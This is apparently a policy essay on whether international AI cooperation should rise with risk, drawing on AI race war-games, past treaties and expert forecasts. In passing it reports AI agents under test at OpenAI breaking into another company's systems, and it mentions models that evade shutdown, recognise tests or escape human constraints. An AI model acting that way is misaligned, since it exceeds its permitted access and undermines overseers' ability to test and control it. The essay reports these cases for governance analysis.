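### Role-played AI crises

In the money games, the experimenter tells players the probability of disaster and they have no reason to dispute it, whereas governments have to choose among conflicting estimates. The players are also mostly students risking money they have just been given, with no voters or generals to answer to. The games also offer nothing like the prize for winning an AI race. In Milinski's game, a player who pays €2 less than the others finishes €2 ahead of them, but cannot use that lead to dominate them.

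Role-playing exercises add rivalry between the players. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research budgets, in secret if they wish, and a facilitator decides what happens. Each team has its own way to win, but some outcomes count as a loss for everyone.

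*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members tend to worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the games included people working in or training for AI development or governance.

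These figures describe who played, but the findings about what happened rest on the memories of three facilitators, who had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. When they write "often" or "usually", they are giving impressions rather than counts, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often cooperation fails.

The facilitators recall that teams found it hard to cooperate. They usually managed it only when a government nationalised its companies or partnered with them. Even after teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another and often deceived one another. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Governments tended to react to problems slowly instead of preparing for them.

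Greater danger did not reliably bring the teams together. As they approached the most advanced AI in the game, they often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. The threat of attack, which Hendrycks and colleagues rely on for deterrence, often deterred no one in these games. Theft of model weights or research secrets was also among the most common events, which would make it hard for any country to count on keeping a lead.

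Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. This may partly reflect the study's design. The facilitators helped create the game, decided how safe each advanced system turned out to be, and then wrote the study. If they believed racing was dangerous, their decisions would tend to make races end badly. None of the 35 in-person games took place in China, so the teams playing Chinese leaders were probably guessing at how those leaders think.

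A role-playing exercise could test the effect of risk more rigorously. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a type of policy game in which organisers vary the conditions and compare the resulting decisions. With enough groups, organisers could present the same AI crisis with a 1% chance of catastrophe to some and a 30% chance to others, then compare how often each set reached agreement. Intelligence Rising was mainly a teaching tool, and its facilitators did not use it this way.

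Running the games made the facilitators themselves much more worried that fear of a rival's AI could start a war. It also led them to think that a good outcome would often require an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would address the fear that those who hold back will end up under the control of those who do not. Players in Milinski's game had no reason to fear this.

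## What states did about earlier dangers

Fear of ending up at a rival's mercy helped defeat the first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if the United Nations took charge of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and three years later it had its own bomb. Since then states have also faced a major nuclear accident, damage to the ozone layer, a banking collapse and a pandemic. Their responses are evidence of what states do about grave dangers, though not of what they should do.

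### Atomic weapons

Few people doubted the danger of atomic weapons in 1946, a year after the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with them. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, told its 12 members that they had to choose between life and death. Under his plan, an international authority would inspect atomic activities everywhere and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were in place.

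The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Either order left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own weapons research while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that other countries were not building bombs in secret. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, American leaders were unwilling to lose their deterrent when they thought Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe and their own conventional forces were shrinking fast.

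The two sides also disagreed about the veto. Baruch insisted that no nation should be able to veto the punishment of a violator (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Gromyko objected that this amounted to revising the UN Charter, according to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946). On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed the Security Council's approval, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

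Better diplomacy might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Time criticised Baruch for treating the slightest suggestion of change as an outrage. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, points out that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they were to operate within the Security Council system. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his either.

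In 1946 the agreement depended mainly on two countries, and it failed because each expected the other to go on building. That is a reason not to rely too much on having few countries involved, even though in theory two countries can sustain any restraint that benefits both.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. They kept their arsenals and promised to pursue disarmament, while all other members gave up the right to build such weapons and accepted inspections. The treaty took effect in 1970, and about 190 states have joined. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but many countries also had other reasons not to build them, such as the cost of a weapons programme or the protection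 of a nuclear ally. India, Israel and Pakistan built their weapons without joining, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test.

### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, which had killed 31 workers and firefighters by September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

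States agreed on a response quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, called in experts from 62 countries, who drafted two conventions within five weeks. Its members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The first, which requires states to give early notice of an accident, took effect a month later. The second, on emergency assistance, took effect in February 1987.

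They could move so fast because much of the text already existed. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces it to two sets of IAEA guidelines from 1984 and 1985, and before those to model agreements of 1967 and a Nordic assistance agreement of 1963. The Soviet Union had helped draft the guidelines on reporting accidents but did not promptly follow them. When reporters asked what difference a convention would have made, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

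The obligation was light, however. A government must give notice only if contamination is likely to cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. It may also insist that other governments keep the details confidential. The conference put aside a Dutch proposal to report every accident that required an emergency response outside the plant. It also left out accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Governments did not decide on compensation either, even though western European countries claimed losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

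The early-notice convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, but its effect is harder to measure. Even if it had been in force in 1986, it might not have sped up the warning from Chernobyl. The head of the Soviet delegation said that officials had not realised the contamination would leave the country. If so, the duty to warn would not yet have applied.

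### The ozone layer

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the UN has since joined.

Most of the damage to the ozone layer came after the treaty. About 10% of the upper ozone layer had gone by the late 1990s, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*, and the largest hole on record appeared in 2006, 19 years after the treaty. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so if governments had waited for the worst damage before acting, it would have lasted a long time.

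The results are the best of the five episodes. The UN's environment programme, UNEP (2022), confirmed that states had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. The largest ozone shortfall over Antarctica in 2025 was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization, WMO (2026). The hole's average extent that season was about 30% smaller than in 2006, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). One season proves little, because the weather changes the hole from year to year, but WMO judges that the ozone layer is on track to recover.

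States tightened the treaty as they learned more. The 1987 text required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, and amendments from 1990 onwards required a complete phase-out. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and that it should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

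The treaty also has a harmful gap. Its negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, assuming that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions of these chemicals are slowing the recovery. Finding such errors depends on continued measurement, but WMO warns that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

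### Banks

The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset value and froze credit in many countries at once. In April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the G20 group of large economies replaced a loose forum of regulators with the Financial Stability Board, whose members come from about two dozen countries. The Basel III rules on bank capital followed in December 2010.

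These rules raised the shareholders' money that banks must hold from 2% to 4.5% of their assets, weighted by risk, and added a buffer of 2.5%. Neither the board nor the committee that wrote the rules can force a country to apply them, but most major financial centres do, including the United States, China and the EU.

One part of the new system comes close to the idea that obligations should rise with risk. Regulators score the largest banks by how much damage their failure would do to the world's financial system. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital. These scores are much easier to calculate than the risk of an unfinished AI model because they depend on things regulators can look up, such as a bank's size and its links to other banks.

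It is harder to show that the reforms have made another crisis less likely. Credit Suisse was on the list of these banks and met its capital requirements, yet in 2023 it needed a rescue takeover backed by the Swiss government. Poorer countries also had little say in rules that affected them, because richer countries dominated the institutions that wrote the rules.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020. Official figures put the deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments largely acted separately, setting different rules on movement and testing and competing for vaccines.

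WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. No single country could veto it. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* reports that Slovakia insisted on a committee vote the day before, and that the committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had already announced that it would leave WHO.

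The agreement still cannot take effect, because negotiators left its most disputed part for an annex. The annex would require countries that find a dangerous pathogen to share samples and genetic data quickly, and would give them access to vaccines and medicines developed from them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African countries want the duty to provide access to have the same force as the duty to share. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay in the country or region of origin. A manufacturer could use them only after signing an access agreement there and a contract with WHO to share the benefits.

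Negotiators missed their first deadline and now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the emergency began. Some delegates to the September 2026 talks thought there was no reason to rush, "given the stakes involved" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). High stakes can therefore slow an agreement by making each government more careful about what it signs.

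### Does a lasting agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the best-developed argument that states cooperate closely only after something has gone badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the British policy institute Chatham House, they write that durable international regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone". They think competition between the United States and China makes binding agreements on AI close to impossible for now, and that a crisis may be needed to change this.

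On this account, a crisis makes the harm of doing nothing obvious and briefly gives some officials and experts the authority to overcome the usual objections. They then work through whatever institutions and procedures already exist. The opportunity passes once public attention moves on or established interests regain their influence.

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that many crises do not lead to lasting international cooperation. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked users out of their files and demanded a ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed how it handles such emergencies, but little new international governance followed because no institution was responsible for providing it. They conclude from this attack, the financial crisis and COVID-19 that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting cooperation if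 its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to coordinate the response.

The Montreal Protocol is the hardest case for this argument, since states agreed to large cuts before most of the harm had occurred. Wilkinson and colleagues could count the discovery of the ozone hole as a shock, but it was a scientific measurement, not a disaster with victims. Counting it would weaken their claim considerably, because it would mean that a clear warning is sometimes enough. The Kigali Amendment, which they cite as a model of good preparation, did not follow a sudden disaster either.

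COVID-19 is a problem for any simple argument that greater danger brings closer cooperation. By the time states reached agreement, the pandemic had killed at least 200,000 times as many people as were known by September 1986 to have died from Chernobyl. Yet the Chernobyl conventions took five months, while the Pandemic Agreement took more than five years and is still incomplete. Wilkinson and colleagues explain the difference by the conditions for cooperation that were missing during the pandemic: people disputed where the virus came from and distrusted experts, governments blamed one another, and WHO was weak.

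This explanation is plausible, but the conditions come from the same few cases they are supposed to explain. Chernobyl, which the paper mentions but does not study in detail, meets only some of them. An institution existed, but the harm was very unequal and everyone could blame one government. States agreed anyway, perhaps because the conventions required so little of them. Equal harm may matter more when an agreement requires more of states.

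### Risk, harm or cost

The table sets out the same facts for each episode, with the two nuclear weapons agreements listed separately.

| Agreement | Danger as people saw it | Harm by then | Who could block it | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic war | Two cities destroyed | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Effectively dead within a year | No agreement |
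| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Many more nuclear-armed states | No use in war since 1945 | Nobody, but states could stay out | 23 years after the first bombs | About 190 members; nine nuclear-armed states |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Fallout crossing borders | 31 known deaths | In practice the main nuclear countries, since adoption was by consensus | 5 months | 136 parties to the early-notice convention; effect unclear |
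| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Radiation damage worldwide | Ozone loss, most of it still to come | In practice the main producers | 13 years after the first warning | Nearly 99% of banned substances phased out |
| Financial Stability Board and Basel III, 2009–10 | Collapse of the financial system | Over $2 trillion lost | In practice the main financial centres | 7 months for the board, 27 for the rules | More capital; protection disputed |
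| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Another pandemic | Over 7 million recorded deaths | Nobody for the main text; the annex awaits consensus | Over 5 years | Not yet in force |

Greater danger did not always bring closer cooperation. Atomic war was arguably the gravest of these dangers, yet the attempt to control it in 1946 failed. Visible harm does not explain the pattern either, since it was enormous in 1945 and during the pandemic but limited when states agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Harm seems to have affected when governments acted more than how far they were willing to bind themselves.

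How much states had to give up fits the pattern better. Governments give up little by agreeing to report accidents. A fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes. Bank capital rules were more burdensome, but regulators already wanted stronger banks at home, and common rules reduced the fear of losing business to countries with weaker rules. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have required two rivals to give up what each considered vital to its survival.

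How easy an agreement was to keep has to be judged separately from whether states accepted it, or the reasoning is circular. In 1987, companies did not have substitutes ready for every use of CFCs, and demand for substitutes grew partly because of the market expected under the Montreal Protocol. States can therefore make restraint easier by agreeing to it early, provided companies believe the limits will last.

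Risk seems to have mattered more once an institution was in place. Parties to the Montreal Protocol deepened their cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals as the scientific evidence grew, and the rules for large banks require more capital as the danger from a bank's failure increases. Both depended on an agreed way to measure the danger, which AI still lacks. Cutting the chemicals also became cheaper over the same period, so the evidence alone may not explain why states deepened the cuts.

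Five episodes are too few to separate these explanations reliably. If danger, harm, veto power, cost and the number of important players could each be only high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table covers at most six. Wilkinson and colleagues also chose their three cases partly for the variety of the responses. Comparing those cases can suggest why some crises led to more action than others, but it cannot show that a crisis was necessary, because all three were crises.

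Famous agreements are also easier to find than talks that failed quietly or never began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of 40 crises led to lasting agreements, and that three more agreements came about without a crisis. A historian who looked only at the nine agreements would find that two thirds followed a crisis, but would miss the 34 crises (85%) that led to no lasting agreement.

Near misses are especially likely to be missing from the record because governments often keep them secret. One that became known, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into setting up an emergency hotline. States' responses also depend on the period. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) notes that formal treaties were more likely to gain support at the end of the Second World War than they are now, when overlapping formal and informal bodies handle much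 of global governance.

### Preparing before the crisis

The evidence that preparation helps is stronger than the evidence that a crisis is necessary. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl grew out of existing guidelines, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of an existing forum. An American-led draft on HFCs was ready years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft AI treaties now, so they could adopt them quickly after a crisis. Each draft would set out the main duties and how to enforce them, but would be divided into modules so that states could use only those that fitted the emergency. Governments would also agree on red lines, meaning types and levels of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a response they had already agreed on, such as a duty to report that someone had used AI to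 design a biological weapon.

Other proposals would give national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and set up private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline. Chatham House also recommends national emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance and that courts can check. Developers would build in ways to shut a system down, and teams of experts from allied countries would help investigate incidents and agree on who or what caused them. Most of these steps need no treaty, so states could start on them while they still disagree about binding limits.

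The history also suggests two weaknesses in the plan. Voluntary guidelines may do little in the first hours of an emergency, as the Soviet delay over Chernobyl showed. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest leaving difficult questions about enforcement, sovereignty and who bears the costs until states are ready to approve the treaty. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement similarly put off their hardest question, which is now keeping the agreement from taking effect. Postponement worked better for ozone, where the first treaty imposed real cuts and later talks only had to deepen them.

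An agreement prepared for use after a crisis also assumes that governments will still be able to act on it. That is reasonable for a failure of the banking system or a cyberattack on hospitals, but much less so for a loss of control over AI from which people cannot recover. To prevent that, states would have to act on a warning, as they did with ozone depletion.

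## Who judges the level of risk, and how far they disagree

Governments that act on a warning are relying on an estimate of the risk. If their estimates differ widely, following the principle that cooperation should rise with risk would lead them to different conclusions about how closely to cooperate.

### One catastrophe, two probabilities

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are considering a limit on AI development that would cost each of them $500 billion. If both kept to it, the limit would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $10 trillion. The first state thinks the chance is 1% without the limit, so it expects the limit to save it $50 billion, a tenth of what the limit costs. The second thinks the chance is 20%, so it expects to save $1 trillion, twice the cost.

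Both states are applying proportionality correctly. The first concludes that they should do little more than share test results, while the second wants verified limits. These limits are justified if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, but the principle does not specify whose estimate to use. A treaty with risk tiers would have the same problem, because the two states would put the same system in different tiers.

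If states average their estimates, they can still disagree about which average to use. The ordinary average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, which is high enough to justify the limit, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 4.5%, which is too low. Both are respectable ways to combine forecasts. States also have a reason to exaggerate their estimates if they know someone will average them.

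The two states could still reach an agreement. Both would accept any equally effective measure that cost them less than $50 billion each. The second state could also pay the first to join, since the second gains $500 billion from the limit and the first loses $450 billion. But such payments reward a state for appearing unworried.

A conditional agreement may suit them better. The limit could take effect only if an agreed warning sign appeared, such as a test showing that a model can evade shutdown. If the first state thinks the sign has a 2% chance of appearing, its expected cost is only $10 billion. The second state would get the limit in the circumstances it fears most.

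Chatham House therefore goes too far in writing that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk". Its related point about enforcement is stronger, because states can keep an agreement while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is, but not while constantly disputing whether someone has broken it. A conditional agreement also needs a test that both sides trust, but AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

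### What the scientific assessments settle

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is part of a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit so that institutions could respond in proportion to the severity and likelihood of AI's risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025. A writing team led by Yoshua Bengio had full discretion over the text. Advisers nominated by governments and international organisations gave technical feedback but had no veto. The nominating countries included China but not the United States, although several writers work at American institutions.

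Its firmest findings concern harms that are already happening. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, though nobody has good data on how often. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states use it in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It is also unclear how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still stop people from making biological weapons with a model's help. The evidence on dangers that depend on future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The evidence is therefore weakest for some of the risks that would justify the tightest cooperation.

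The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years, according to Minkara. They include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian, and serve in a personal capacity. In July the panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) by "broad consensus", which means no member had to endorse every point.

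The panel is confident that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. It cannot say, however, how likely it is that someone will use AI to start a pandemic. Studies show AI is reducing the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

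There is also little evidence on whether existing rules work. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that people rarely measure their effects. The two states in the example might therefore disagree about how well the limit would work, as well as about the danger. If the second state thought the limit would cut the risk by only a tenth, its expected saving would fall from $1 trillion to $200 billion, and it would refuse too.

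In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined how AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. Its paper *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it observes that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is a good reason for governments to share incident reports, whatever probability they assign to catastrophe.

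### How independent the assessors are

The two assessments overlap too much to confirm each other independently. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two of the UN panel's members were senior advisers to the earlier project, and the *Preliminary Report* cites the earlier assessment on several central points. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 study is a partly separate check, because researchers in Beijing and Cambridge jointly led it. It too finds that scientists do not understand well enough what could trigger a catastrophe.

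The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works much faster than its best-known model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*. The AI panel published within a year of the resolution that created it. This is partly because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel does not submit its findings for UN approval. That protects the science from political bargaining, but it also means that no government has accepted the findings and any government can ignore them.

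Even annual reports may be too infrequent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next one for a UN meeting in May 2027. The *Preliminary Report* gives a doubling time of 4.6 months for METR's time horizon, which is slower than METR's November figure. Even at that rate, the time horizon would grow about 4.5-fold between the two reports. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs in the meantime.

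The UN resolution also bars the panel from considering military AI, so an assessment meant to give rivals a shared view of the danger leaves out what the United States and China may fear most from each other.

Some critics question the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties give a government that dislikes the panel's findings an easy reason to dismiss them, though the ties do not show that a finding is wrong.

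### How far the experts disagree

Surveys supply the probabilities that the UN panel declines to give. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those they invited, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which specialists debated long-term risks with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Their median estimates were:

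| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2% |
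| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.4% |

The first two rows cannot both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and so cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. The researchers were randomly assigned different versions of the question, and the narrower version produced the higher number. Wording alone can apparently double an estimate, which would be enough to change a system's tier in a treaty.

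Wording affects timelines even more. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the equivalent date for automating every occupation at 2116. The two milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap is due more to how the questions were worded than to what the researchers expect from AI.

More recent forecasts also differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happened within the century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace a company's own AI researchers in 2027. That milestone is narrower, but a government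 would plan very differently depending on which forecast it believed.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion, but the two groups remained far apart. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and found none that seemed likely to close more than a small part of the gap. Negotiators who wanted to make an agreement conditional on a warning sign could therefore struggle to find one that both sides considered decisive.

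Forecasters build a reputation by being right about many events, which is impossible for human extinction. Their record on AI progress is easier to check, and it gives some reason for concern. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress may still be right about catastrophe, but their error weakens the case for relying on a low estimate that assumes slow progress. All the catastrophe estimates in the table predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

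### What the public supports

In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population, but the difference is large.

People who like AI may still want rules for it. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 76% expected international law to be part of it. These answers show broad approval of international regulation but not support for any particular treaty, since the questions included nothing about what respondents would have to give up.

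Gallup came closer to asking what people would give up. In spring 2025 it asked some 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible. About 80% chose the rules. But Gallup did not ask how much delay they would accept, or whether they would still accept it if China did not slow down. A better survey would describe a treaty that put foreign inspectors in American data centres, tell different groups that it required different sacrifices, and find the point at which support fell. Running the same survey in China would be harder, because people there may hesitate to contradict official policy.

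Polls can still help states decide what to do. The treaty proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have a political council decide how much risk to tolerate. How much danger to accept in exchange for faster medical research, for example, is a value judgement, and the people who would live with the result have a right to be heard. But majority opinion does not change how likely a catastrophe is, and voters in one country cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in another. A government could therefore be right to join an unpopular treaty, or to reject a popular one that would not work.

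### How governments describe the danger

President Trump's account of the danger changed several times in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

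Trump came to acknowledge more of the danger but did not accept strict rules. He gave no probability, and his position on regulation depended partly on China's progress. So convincing the American government that the risk is higher might not be enough to win its support for a treaty.

Also in November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi exists to explain the Party's thinking, so the essay is better evidence of official concern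 than an academic article would be. But it doesn't commit China to anything, and a country that is behind in AI has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down.

In the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that governments compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. In the scholar's view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as essential partners in controlling it, Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its expertise in regulation, and China's description of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. By late 2026 the American president was playing down the danger to human survival and a Chinese Communist Party journal was stressing it. This reversal is easier to explain if official statements follow politics as well as evidence. The scholar concludes that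 a single agreed account of AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and that countries should try different models of governance and compare the results. That could work only for harms that countries can recover and learn from.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Governments that agree about how little they know may still disagree about what to do. In a UN press release, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act together without delay because "the cost of waiting is rising". The World Internet Conference also favours precaution where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It wants developers to test systems before release, set capability thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the systems down.

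The case for waiting is that early rules may be bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective measures. A treaty is harder to correct than a national law, since every member has to agree to the change.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel treated careless testing by companies as unexplained behavior by machines. They argue that holding companies liable for the damage they cause is reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about extinction. Liability would deal with many ordinary failures, but courts can award damages only after the harm, and the UN panel points out that some losses would be too large for any one company to cover.

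The example of the two states can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose a government gives equal weight to the 1% and 20% estimates. If it adopts the limit now, it gains $500 billion if 20% is right and loses $450 billion if 1% is right, for an average gain of $25 billion. Now suppose that a year's research would reveal which estimate is correct, and that one of the 20 percentage points of risk falls within that year. If the government waits, it gains $450 billion by adopting the limit if 20% is right, and it gains and loses nothing by not adopting it if 1% is right. The average gain from waiting is $225 billion, nine times the gain from adopting the limit now.

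The case for waiting assumes that states will still be able to impose the limit in a year. By then, a rival might have pulled ahead or thieves might have published a dangerous model's weights. In this example, waiting is better as long as the chance that states can still impose the limit is above 11%. If the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion, that chance would have to be above 79%. A government should therefore be more certain that it can act later before it waits on a risk of greater harm.

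The calculation also assumes that the evidence will arrive within a year, which favours waiting, but the surveys give little reason to expect it that soon. Even a government that prefers to wait has good reason to help build testing institutes, develop verification methods and draft an agreement in the meantime, because this work makes it more likely that the limit will still be possible when the evidence comes.

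## The institutions states have built for AI, and how far each binds them

Governments have begun some of this preparation. Since 2023 they have held four AI summits, linked their testing institutes, opened a human rights treaty on AI for signature, and signed a separate treaty to found an international organisation in Shanghai. None of these arrangements limits how capable or dangerous a system anyone may build.

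| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force and powers | Risks covered | One product | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | 28 countries and the EU at the first | Voluntary, no powers | Catastrophe at first, later mostly economic and social questions | Safety promises from 16 companies | Shared information |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding, without China | Voluntary; no power to demand a model | Harmful answers, fraud, cyberattacks | A safety test in ten languages | Common tests |
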